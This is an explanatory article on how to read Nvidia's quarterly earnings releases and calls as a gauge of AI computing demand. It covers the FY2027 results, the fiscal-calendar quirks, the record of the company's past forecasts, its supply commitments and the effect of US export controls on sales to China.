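# Nvidia's quarterly earnings calls as a measure of demand for AI computing

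## What does Nvidia report each quarter, and how do analysts read it?

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips used to train and run most large AI models. The chips are still called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the company started out making them for video games, but its most important product today is a full rack of processors, memory and networking equipment for a data center. Nvidia is listed in the United States, so it must publish its accounts every quarter. It also holds a quarterly earnings call, as most large listed companies do, where executives answer questions from the financial analysts who follow the stock.

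No public body counts how much AI computing the world buys, so investors, journalists and researchers use Nvidia's accounts as a proxy. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Sales to data centers made up 93% of revenue in the 2026 quarter.

### A results day

Nvidia publishes its results soon after the New York stock market closes at 4 p.m. It first issues a press release with the headline figures, unaudited accounts, a long list of product announcements and a forecast for the next quarter, which Nvidia calls its outlook and most analysts call guidance. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, goes through the figures in more detail in a written note released at the same time, called the CFO commentary.

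Nvidia files both documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as exhibits to a Form 8-K, the form companies use to report important events. It did so for the results it released in November 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). A year later, it filed the 8-K at 4:20 p.m., according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The call usually follows at 5 p.m. Eastern time, which is when Nvidia (2026) scheduled the call for its August results. Anyone can listen to the webcast, but only analysts ask questions. Their questions are the only part of the day that Nvidia does not script, and they sometimes prompt Nvidia to give a definition or caveat that is missing from the documents.

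Nvidia also files a 10-Q, the full quarterly report to the SEC. Its notes cover details that a press release can leave out, such as how much revenue came from the largest customers, what the company owes its suppliers, and legal risks. Nvidia usually files the 10-Q on results day. In November 2026 it promised the document only in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*), and it still had not filed it by 4 December.

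### Who covers what on the call

Kress and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, normally divide the call between them. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) is the transcript of a typical call, held on 20 May 2026. Kress read prepared remarks, and Huang answered seven of the eight analysts who asked questions, then closed the call.

Kress mostly gave numbers. She started with revenue by category, then turned to supply, of which Nvidia had lined up $145 billion, counting inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments. She then covered margins and cash, and ended by forecasting revenue of $91 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%.

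Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked whether Nvidia could keep growing faster than the capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, that run the largest data centers. Huang said it should, for two reasons. He said hyperscalers will keep spending because computing capacity now brings in revenue, and that Nvidia also sells to smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments, whose spending is separate from that of the hyperscalers. These customers buy complete systems and don't design their own chips, so Nvidia gets a larger share of their spending.

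Outsiders can check the second reason against later results. The first is a seller's view of its customers' prospects, and Huang gave no figure for the return those customers earn. He was also less precise with numbers than Kress. He put hyperscalers' capital expenditure at $1 trillion "this year", while Kress had said earlier on the same call that analysts expected it to pass $1 trillion in 2027. The prepared remarks are therefore a better source for figures than the rest of the call.

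Kerravala (2026) recounts in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Kress therefore led the 17 November call as both interim chief executive and CFO. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.

### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year (FY) ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the year in which it ends. FY2027 therefore began in January 2026, and its third quarter ran from late July to late October 2026. Even specialist sites get the year wrong. TechPowerUp reprinted the November release under the headline *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which gives the fiscal year as 2026 instead of 2027 and calls revenue earnings.

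Nvidia's quarters end about four weeks after the calendar quarters on which the big hyperscalers report, so its sales and their spending cover slightly different months. Because 52 weeks make only 364 days, Nvidia also adds a week to its fiscal year every five or six years to keep the end date from drifting. FY2027 is one of those years, and the extra week falls in the fourth quarter.

### The new reporting categories

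Until the spring of 2026 Nvidia sorted its sales by market, with separate lines for data centers, gaming, professional graphics and cars. On the May call Kress replaced these with two "market platforms". Edge Computing now takes in PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and radio base stations. Data Center has two parts:

- **Hyperscale** covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. Huang counted "five or six" such customers at one point in the call and up to seven at another.
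- **ACIE** stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, and covers everyone else who runs a data center. National or "sovereign" AI projects belong here too.

The table gives data-center revenue in billions of dollars. The annual totals come from Nvidia's year-end results, published before the change. For FY2027, the first-quarter split comes from the May call, the second-quarter split from S&P Global (2026) and the third-quarter split from secwatch.observer.

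| Period | Data center | Hyperscale | ACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 15.0 | – | – |
| FY2024 | 47.5 | – | – |
| FY2025 | 115.2 | – | – |
| FY2026 | 193.7 | – | – |
| Q1 FY2027 (to 26 April 2026) | 75 | 38 | 37 |
| Q2 FY2027 (to 26 July 2026) | 89.0 | 48.7 | 40.3 |
| Q3 FY2027 (to 25 October 2026) | 107.6 | 60.1 | 47.5 |

In three quarters of FY2027, Nvidia sold about $272 billion of data-center equipment, 40% more than in all of FY2026 and about 18 times as much as in FY2023.

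The split is most useful for judging how much Nvidia depends on a few very large buyers. In August Kress said that about half of the data-center business came from customers other than the hyperscalers. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, took this as a rebuttal to those who see a bubble. Kress's figure was right for the first quarter, but ACIE's share fell to 45% in the second and 44% in the third.

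The revenue split is a poor guide to who uses the computing. On the May call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research asked where Nvidia counts the "neoclouds", young companies such as CoreWeave that rent out GPUs, and Huang confirmed that they belong in ACIE. But Kress had just said that Nvidia would supply the AI developer Anthropic through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as CoreWeave. Demand from one developer therefore appears in both revenue lines, depending on who owns the data center. A rise in ACIE could mean that factories and banks are buying AI systems, or that the same few AI labs are renting from more cloud providers.

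Kress gave growth rates for some of the pieces in May (AI-cloud revenue had more than tripled in a year, and sovereign revenue had risen by more than 80%) but no dollar amounts. Nvidia once reported gaming separately but now includes it in Edge Computing. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia also does not separate sales for training AI models from sales for running them. That may be the most serious gap for anyone trying to tell whether the buildout rests on research or on paying users.

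### The November 2026 results, line by line

Analysts judge Nvidia's revenue against the consensus, the average of their own forecasts. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) puts the consensus for this quarter at $109.1 billion, so revenue of $115.8 billion was a "beat" of about 6%. To a large extent, though, Nvidia beat its own forecast, since in August it had told analysts to expect $108.0 billion and their average ended up within about 1% of that figure.

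Data center revenue was $107.6 billion against a consensus forecast of $101.87 billion, and that difference accounts for most of the surprise. Edge Computing brought in the remaining $8.2 billion, up 42% from a year earlier.

Analysts also forecast Hyperscale and ACIE separately, since one can fall short of forecasts even when the total is strong. In the second quarter, Hyperscale came in 11.7% above consensus and ACIE 4.1% below, according to S&P Global.

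In the third quarter, ACIE revenue was up 195% over the year, but most of that growth happened last winter. The published growth rates imply that ACIE revenue was about $16 billion in the quarter to October 2025, slightly less than in the quarter before. By the quarter to April 2026 it had reached $37 billion. In the two quarters since, revenue from Hyperscale, which covers the largest buyers, has grown faster, by 28% and then 23%, compared with roughly 8% and then 18% for ACIE. Huang had predicted in May that ACIE would grow faster in both the near term and the long term, and two quarters are too few to settle whether he was right.

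**Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. It was 74.8% under standard US accounting rules (GAAP), against 75.0% in the second quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. Gross margin normally falls when a seller has to cut prices to keep volumes up, so a steady margin alongside 20% quarterly growth is a sign of strong demand, though an imperfect one because component costs also affect the margin.

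Profit is a worse guide to demand than revenue, because Nvidia owns large stakes in other companies and GAAP profit includes the gains on them. From the second quarter to the third, operating income rose 22% but net income rose only 9%, largely because the second quarter's profit had included $7.8 billion of such gains.

Adjusted ("non-GAAP") earnings, which exclude these gains, were $2.68 a share, against a consensus of $2.48. Wheatley describes the adjusted figure as earnings before costs such as stock compensation, but Nvidia stopped excluding that cost at the start of FY2027, so comparisons with earlier periods need the restated non-GAAP figures.

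**Receivables.** Customers owed Nvidia $81.0 billion at the end of October, up from $38.5 billion in January (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Sales also grew over those months, so the average wait for payment is the better measure. Kress put it at 45 days for the first quarter and expected the mid-50s for the second. The same calculation (receivables divided by revenue, times the 91 days in the quarter) gives about 60 days for the July quarter and 64 for the October quarter. Easier payment terms and a rush of deliveries late in the quarter would both raise this figure, and the balance sheet alone can't show which one did.

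**Products.** Nvidia called the launch of Vera Rubin, its newest generation of data-center systems, the fastest product ramp in its history. Kress had used almost the same words in May about the previous generation, Blackwell. Both statements may be true, but Nvidia gave no count of systems shipped and no average price, as Blackwood observes, so outsiders cannot measure the ramp. Kerravala gives slightly firmer evidence, reporting that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell systems had needed.

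### The fourth-quarter outlook and its extra week

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending 31 January 2027. The forecast assumes no sales of data-center processors to China. Analysts' consensus had been $125.1 billion. The forecast is about 12% above the third quarter's revenue of $115.8 billion.

But the fourth quarter has 14 weeks and the third had 13. Average weekly revenue was $8.91 billion in the third quarter, on total revenue of $115.8 billion. It would rise about 4%, to $9.29 billion, if fourth-quarter revenue matches the $130.0 billion forecast. Across Nvidia's forecast range, the weekly rise would be between 1% and 7%. Revenue rose 20% in the third quarter, which was the same length as the second.

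Comparisons with the previous year need the same correction. Wheatley reports that the outlook implies growth of about 90%, which is right for the totals, but growth per week is about 77%.

Dividing by weeks also has a weakness, because it treats every week as alike. Nvidia sells expensive racks, and its deliveries depend on when suppliers finish parts and when customers have a building with power. Kress said in May that the pace of the Vera Rubin launch would depend on how long it takes to put such complex systems together. If suppliers can deliver only a fixed number of parts by the end of January, a 14th week adds little, and the underlying rise is closer to 12%. If output runs steadily, 4% is about right. Nvidia has not said how much revenue it expects from the additional week, so the underlying rise is best read as a range, with the headline figure at the high end.

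The margin forecast deserves as much attention as the revenue. Nvidia expects gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72%, about three percentage points lower than in the third quarter. At the midpoint, Nvidia would sell more each week than in the third quarter but earn almost the same gross profit, $6.64 billion a week compared with $6.67 billion.

Kress also raised the growth forecast for FY2028 from 70% to about 75%. This figure is lowered by the calendar, because FY2028 has 52 weeks and FY2027 has 53. Adjusted for the difference, the forecast is about 78%.

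## How well have Nvidia's forecasts held up?

The AI boom first showed up in Nvidia's forecasts in May 2023. Revenue has beaten the top of the forecast range in all fourteen quarters Nvidia has reported since then. The record before 2023 is worse, with two large misses in four years.

### The May 2023 outlook

On 24 May 2023, Nvidia (2023) reported revenue of $7.19 billion for the quarter just ended and forecast $11.00 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the next quarter. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion for the next quarter, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q1 2024 earnings results beat EPS & revenue expectations*, so Nvidia's forecast was more than 50% higher. Huang said Nvidia was "significantly increasing our supply to meet surging demand".

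Even that forecast was too low. Three months later Nvidia (2023) reported revenue of $13.51 billion, 23% above the forecast's midpoint. Data-center revenue rose from $4.28 billion to $10.32 billion in one quarter, which accounts for nearly all of the total growth. Nvidia had made the forecast more than three weeks into the quarter, as it usually does.

Nvidia's forecasts have not exceeded analysts' expectations by as much since. In May 2024, Nvidia forecast revenue of $28 billion, 4.5% more than the $26.8 billion analysts expected (Fortune, 2024). In November 2026, the gap was about 4%.

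### Outlook and result since 2023

The table compares the midpoint of each outlook with the revenue Nvidia later reported, in billions of dollars. Each outlook had a range of 2% above or below the midpoint.

| Quarter | Outlook | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 FY2024 (to July 2023) | 11.0 | 13.51 | +22.8% |
| Q3 FY2024 | 16.0 | 18.12 | +13.3% |
| Q4 FY2024 | 20.0 | 22.10 | +10.5% |
| Q1 FY2025 (to April 2024) | 24.0 | 26.04 | +8.5% |
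| Q2 FY2025 | 28.0 | 30.04 | +7.3% |
| Q3 FY2025 | 32.5 | 35.08 | +7.9% |
| Q4 FY2025 | 37.5 | 39.33 | +4.9% |
| Q1 FY2026 (to April 2025) | 43.0 | 44.06 | +2.5% |
| Q2 FY2026 | 45.0 | 46.74 | +3.9% |
| Q3 FY2026 | 54.0 | 57.01 | +5.6% |
| Q4 FY2026 | 65.0 | 68.13 | +4.8% |
| Q1 FY2027 (to April 2026) | 78.0 | 81.62 | +4.6% |
| Q2 FY2027 | 91.0 | 96.22 | +5.7% |
| Q3 FY2027 | 108.0 | 115.8 | +7.2% |

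For example, Nvidia forecast revenue of $91.0 billion for Q2 FY2027, plus or minus 2%, or between $89.2 billion and $92.8 billion. It reported $96.2 billion, which was $5.2 billion (5.7%) above the midpoint and $3.4 billion above the top of the range.

The smallest difference, 2.5%, came in the quarter when new US export rules stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. When Nvidia gave its next outlook, $45.0 billion, it said the figure allowed for about $8.0 billion of lost H20 revenue.

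Nvidia's results came in above the midpoint of its forecast fourteen quarters in a row. If the midpoint were Nvidia's best guess, about half the results should have fallen below it, and the chance of such a streak would be about 1 in 16,000 if the quarters were independent. The quarters aren't independent, because one long boom could lead a forecaster to guess too low repeatedly. But a forecaster who keeps guessing too low normally adjusts, and Nvidia has had three and a half years to do so.

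The similar size of the errors also suggests deliberate caution. In the four quarters from Q3 FY2024 to Q2 FY2025, revenue beat the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast by $2.1 billion, $2.1 billion, $2.0 billion and $2.0 billion, while quarterly revenue grew by two-thirds. Surprises in demand would be unlikely to produce such even errors. Nvidia could have produced them by subtracting a fixed amount from the revenue it expected, or by counting only the parts that suppliers had firmly promised and then selling whatever else arrived.

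A result 5% above the forecast is normal for Nvidia and is little evidence of whether demand has picked up. A result within the forecast range would be much more informative. Over the last eight quarters, revenue exceeded the forecast by an average of 4.9%. The same difference in the current quarter would bring revenue to about $136 billion, against the forecast of $130.0 billion.

### The misses of 2019 and 2022

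In November 2018 Nvidia forecast revenue of $2.70 billion for the quarter to January 2019. On 28 January it cut the forecast to $2.20 billion, and actual revenue was 18% below the original forecast. Gaming was then Nvidia's largest business, and cryptocurrency miners had been buying gaming cards in bulk. When cryptocurrency prices collapsed, distributors and shops were left with unsold cards.

By November, Nvidia had lowered its forecast to allow for the surplus. But it misjudged consumer demand, especially in China, and gamers' willingness to pay for its expensive new Turing cards. Several data-center deals also failed to close in the last month of the quarter because customers had become more cautious.

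In a similar second miss, Nvidia forecast revenue of $8.10 billion for the quarter to July 2022, then warned on 8 August that it would report about $6.70 billion, 17% below the midpoint of its forecast range. Gaming revenue had fallen 44% from the previous quarter as the pandemic boom faded and retailers ran down their stocks. Nvidia took charges of about $1.32 billion, mainly for inventory it no longer expected to sell, and its gross margin fell to 43.5% from 65.5% the quarter before. Revenue fell again the next quarter, to $5.93 billion.

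Kress attributed the 2022 charges partly to long-term purchase commitments that Nvidia had made when components were scarce. The company had ordered heavily and had to take delivery even after demand fell.

In both cases Nvidia knew what it had shipped to distributors but knew little about who was using the cards and why. In May 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to disclose how much cryptocurrency mining had lifted its gaming sales in FY2018. Data-center customers order further ahead and deal with Nvidia more directly, so a sudden buildup of unsold cards in shops is no longer the main danger. But many of these customers rent the computing out, and Nvidia still depends on them to judge what the final users will want.

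### The Blackwell delay

In 2024, production problems delayed the ramp-up of Blackwell, the successor to Hopper. On the May call, Huang said shipments would start in the second quarter of FY2025 and ramp up in the third. By the August call, Nvidia had moved the ramp-up to the fourth quarter. Kress said the company had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, to improve the yield, or the share of chips that work. She expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter. Huang said the mask change was complete and hadn't altered the chip's functions.

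Neither of them presented this as a delay, and a listener had to compare the two calls to see that the schedule had slipped. In the press release for the August results, Nvidia (2024) said only that Blackwell samples were shipping and that "the anticipation for Blackwell is incredible". But the accounts showed that gross margin had fallen from 78.4% to 75.1%, partly because Nvidia wrote down low-yielding Blackwell material. In October 2024 Huang called the problem a design flaw and said it was entirely Nvidia's fault.

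Blackwell recovered quickly, bringing in $11 billion in the fourth quarter, well above the "several billion" Nvidia had forecast. Total revenue beat the outlook throughout because customers who could not yet get Blackwell kept buying Hopper. Strong total revenue can therefore hide problems with Nvidia's most important product, as long as customers are willing to buy the older one.

In February 2026 Kress said that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would begin production shipments in the second half of the year, and it did. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Vera Rubin's revenue in the October quarter at $20 billion, nearly double Blackwell's revenue in its first big quarter.

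### Why supply shapes the outlook

Nvidia designs its processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked to supply data to the processor fast enough. The processor and memory are then mounted side by side on a common base, a step called advanced packaging, before other firms assemble boards and racks. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished systems, even when customers want more.

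New packaging lines and memory plants take a long time to build, and Nvidia has warned investors that lead times for some products can exceed twelve months. Nvidia therefore orders most of what it sells several quarters in advance. By the time Kress gives a quarter's outlook, the main uncertainties are how much suppliers will deliver and how fast the racks will pass their tests.

In August, Kress said supply would remain a bottleneck through at least FY2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). On 1 December she repeated that demand exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia's revenue outlook mostly forecasts how much it can deliver. It sets a minimum for demand but does not show how much more customers would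 have bought. It would also be slow to show a fall in demand, because Nvidia could keep filling its backlog for some time after new orders weakened.

### From $145 billion to $390 billion

The orders themselves may be a better guide to what Nvidia expects. In Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in February, Kress said the company had secured inventory and capacity "further out in time than usual". The totals have risen quickly since:

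- **April 2026:** $145 billion, including inventory.
- **July 2026:** $279 billion.
- **October 2026:** $390 billion.

The last two figures come from secwatch.observer, which calls them "supply commitments" and does not say whether they include inventory. Nvidia held about $26 billion of inventory at the end of April. If the later totals include inventory, the rise from April to July was 92%. If they exclude it, the comparable April figure is about $119 billion and the rise was 134%. The growth is very large either way, but an exact rate across the three figures can't be given until the definition is confirmed in the 10-Q. Shilov also reports a total of $540 billion, which is not comparable because it adds commitments to customers.

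At a gross margin of 71.5%, the middle of the fourth-quarter outlook, Nvidia spends about 28.5 cents on supplies and production for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, $390 billion of supply would support almost $1.4 trillion of sales. Nvidia's forecasts for the fourth quarter and FY2028 add up to about $870 billion. Either the orders run well into FY2029, Nvidia expects to sell more than it has forecast, or the $390 billion includes payments that will not become products in the forecast period.

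Orders on this scale are stronger evidence than a forecast, because Nvidia loses money if demand falls short. But they show what Nvidia's managers believe, and its customers may not have made equally firm commitments. Nvidia also has other reasons to order early, such as locking in prices, keeping scarce packaging and memory away from competitors, and persuading suppliers to build new plants. Higher memory prices also raise the dollar total of the orders, even if the number of parts stays the same.

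The danger is a repeat of 2022 on a far larger scale. The $390 billion in orders is more than three times Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, and well above the $229 billion of shareholders' equity on its July balance sheet. Nvidia could probably cancel, postpone or reuse some of the orders, but writing off a tenth of them would cost $39 billion, half of the October quarter's operating income, just as sales were falling.

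### The long-range forecasts

In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia could foresee $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin sales from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Nvidia had already made about a quarter of these sales, since its data-center revenue was roughly $132 billion in the first three quarters of FY2026.

Nvidia does not publish a running total for the two generations, but total data-center revenue gives an upper limit. That revenue came to $465 billion from late January 2025 to 25 October 2026. If data centers bring in 93% of revenue again this quarter, the total will be around $548 billion at the end of December. The forecast would be wrong only if older chips made up almost $50 billion of that. Hopper, the main older line, was down to about $2 billion a quarter by October 2025. The forecast has therefore very nearly come true, and it was probably too low.

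In the spring of 2026 Nvidia extended the claim to $1 trillion through calendar 2027, and Kress said in May that she had "full confidence" in it. The outcome is not yet known, but Nvidia's newer forecast for FY2028 implies a higher total. Together, the two forecasts imply data-center sales of nearly $1.3 trillion over the three fiscal years, passing $1 trillion around October 2027. Some of those sales will be of products outside the two generations the claim covers, but hardly enough to bring the total below $1 trillion.

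In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70% for fiscal 2028. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the forecast was about $100 billion above what analysts expected. Nvidia raised the growth figure to about 75% on its November call (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia Boosts Next Year's Revenue Forecast As Board Rules Out Huang's Return*), and Kress reaffirmed it on 1 December.

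The dollar amount depends on a quarter that has not ended:

- FY2027 revenue: 81.6 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130.0 = about $424 billion
- FY2028 revenue: 424 × 1.75 = about $741 billion

If fourth-quarter revenue lands at either end of its range, the FY2028 figure moves to about $734 billion or $748 billion.

To reach $741 billion, revenue would have to grow by 15% to 18% in every quarter of FY2028, depending on how much the extra week adds to the current quarter. It grew by 18% to 20% in each of the last three quarters, so Nvidia is forecasting roughly the same pace for another year, from a much higher base. Revenue in the quarter to January 2028 would be around $230 billion, twice that of the quarter to October 2026.

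Nvidia's long record of cautious outlooks is weak support for its current forecast. Those outlooks extended only about ten weeks ahead and covered parts Nvidia had already ordered. The current forecast extends more than a year ahead, and Nvidia has never made one like it, so there are no past results to check it against.

Nvidia's forecast for its full-year FY2027 gross margin has already fallen. In February and again in May, Kress expected a margin in the "mid-70s", but the latest outlook implies just under 74%.

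The first real test of the growth forecast comes in February 2027, when Nvidia gives its outlook for the quarter to April. Steady growth toward $741 billion would require revenue of $142 billion to $149 billion in that quarter. Because Nvidia's revenue usually exceeds its outlook, the midpoint it announces could be about 5% lower and still be consistent with that growth.

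## How have US export controls on China affected the results?

US export controls have nearly removed China from Nvidia's reported data-center sales. Until October 2023, China and a few other restricted countries accounted for 20% to 25% of these sales. In the quarter to July 2026, licensed chips for Chinese customers made up less than 1%. Sales elsewhere grew so fast that the controls noticeably hurt results in only one quarter, in the spring of 2025.

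The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. For most chips, it requires exporters to get a license rather than banning sales outright, and then decides how readily to grant licenses.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses for chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that computed about as fast but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the second limit. On the November 2022 call, Kress said that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the lost revenue. Data-center revenue was $3.83 billion, up 1% from the previous quarter.

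BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange and judged chips by total computing performance and performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed export licenses too.

On the next call, Kress gave the 20% to 25% figure and said she expected those sales to fall significantly and growth in other regions to more than offset the decline. As she predicted, data-center revenue rose 27% in the following quarter while China's share dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage. Morningstar left its valuation of Nvidia unchanged after that call, though it counted the restrictions among its reasons for uncertainty.

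Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. It had about 15% of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, so it was better suited to running AI models than to training them. H20 sales raised China's share again until the next rule stopped them. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. The figure for Q2 FY2026 comes from Kress, as reported by Converge Digest.

| Quarter | Data-center revenue | China's share | Approximate value |
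|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 FY2024 (to October 2023) | 14.5 | 20–25%, with other restricted countries | 2.9–3.6 |
| Q4 FY2024 | 18.4 | Mid-single digits | 0.9 |
| Q1 FY2026 (to April 2025) | 39.1 | 12%, H20 only | 4.6 |
| Q2 FY2026 | 41.1 | Low single digits | 0.4–1.2 |
| Q2 FY2027 (to July 2026) | 89.0 | Under 1%, H200 only | Under 0.9 |

Nvidia defined the share differently from one call to the next, so the table shows the direction better than the exact size of each change.

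### The H20 charge and the lost sales

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The quarter had less than three weeks to run. Nvidia's filings give four figures for the H20:

- **$4.6 billion** of sales made before the rule.
- **$2.5 billion** of further sales that Nvidia could not ship that quarter.
- **$4.5 billion** charged for stock it no longer expected to sell and for parts it had already promised to buy.
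- **$8.0 billion** of sales missing from its outlook for the next quarter.

The $4.5 billion charge is a cost, and the other three figures are revenue. When a company writes down inventory, it lowers the inventory's value on its balance sheet and records the difference as an expense. The write-down did not affect Nvidia's revenue of $44.1 billion, but it cut the company's non-GAAP gross margin from 71.3% to 61.0%. The accounts don't include the unshipped $2.5 billion. With it, revenue would have been about $46.6 billion, or 8% above the midpoint of the outlook instead of 2.5%.

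Lost revenue over the two quarters therefore comes to about $10.5 billion. Adding the charge, for a total of $15 billion, would count much of the loss twice, because Nvidia would have used the written-down stock to fill those orders and had to pay for most of it either way. The $8.0 billion is also Nvidia's own estimate of sales that never happened, so nobody can check it against an actual result.

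Nvidia had warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but reduced it by finding other uses for some of the materials. In the next quarter it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China. It also reversed $180 million of the earlier write-down, which lowered its costs, though Fortune (2025) reported this as a benefit to the "topline", meaning revenue. H20 revenue still fell by about $4 billion from the previous quarter, but total revenue rose 6%.

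### Licenses that brought in little revenue

In July 2025 the US government began to license H20 sales to some Chinese buyers. In August the Trump administration announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, though Kress said on that month's call that it had not published a regulation requiring this. She left H20 sales out of the outlook but said Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the October quarter if geopolitical conditions allowed.

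Actual sales were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the November call. Kress said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China (*Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025)). By then the Chinese government was also an obstacle. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied.

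In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the computing speed of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy to match in January. Its conditions include serving US customers first and limiting shipments to China and Macau to half the volume of that product sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own users to stop unauthorized parties from accessing the chips remotely.

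In February 2026, Kress said Nvidia had approval for small amounts but no revenue, and did not know whether China would let the chips in. She described the same situation in May. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, was the first to report shipments. Kress said H200 products for customers in China had made up less than 1% of data-center revenue, which means less than $890 million, and that the shipments had lowered the company's gross margin.

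### Why the outlook leaves China out

Since November 2025, every Nvidia outlook has assumed no data-center compute revenue from China. An H200 sale there needs a US license, Chinese permission to import and a willing buyer, none of which Nvidia controls. Assuming zero spares the company from guessing, and any sales that do go through help it beat the forecast. But H200 shipments can account for at most about a sixth of the $5.2 billion by which July-quarter revenue beat the midpoint of its forecast.

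The forecast excludes only "compute" sales to China, meaning processors and the systems built around them. It can still include networking equipment for Chinese data centers, gaming cards for Chinese players, and chips for a data center in Malaysia that rents them to a Chinese company.

### Chinese use that the China figures miss

Nvidia's figures for China describe its sales, and a chip can reach a Chinese user without appearing in them.

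In its annual report for FY2025, Nvidia assigned revenue by billing location. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but less than 2% came from products shipped there, because customers were using Singapore to centralize their invoices. China's 13% share in the same report has the same weakness, since the billing location doesn't establish where the chips ended up.

A Chinese company can buy chips through an affiliate in another country. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that such purchases need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). A BIS spokesperson said the requirement had existed since 2023. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether affiliates in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Blackwell chips without licenses. The guidance did not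 require genuine data-center operators to stop using chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Nvidia records a sale to the cloud company that owns the chip.

BIS issued an interim final rule against renting on 16 November 2026, the day before Nvidia's latest call. The rule also requires new licenses for advanced AI chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

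Accounts of the rule's scope differ. CyberScoop describes limits on sales to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which relays an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the rule treats remote access as an export, so Chinese companies need a license to rent large blocks of restricted chips anywhere. The broader reading better fits BIS's stated aim of keeping companies headquartered in countries of concern from training advanced models on US chips.

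The rule could affect business that Nvidia counts as growth outside China. In February Kress named Singapore among the main sources of more than $30 billion in annual sovereign revenue, and in August she mentioned a Malaysian cloud company as an example of new regional customers. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off access, so part of the effect will come after the current quarter. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud deals, not chip orders, that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the rule. Nvidia can probably send the chips elsewhere while demand exceeds supply.

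The new rule was one of several uncertainties about the results on the November call, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Harvey Jones, who chairs Nvidia's board, announced a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls.

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. It was his first such acknowledgment about advanced chips and China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of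 diversion.

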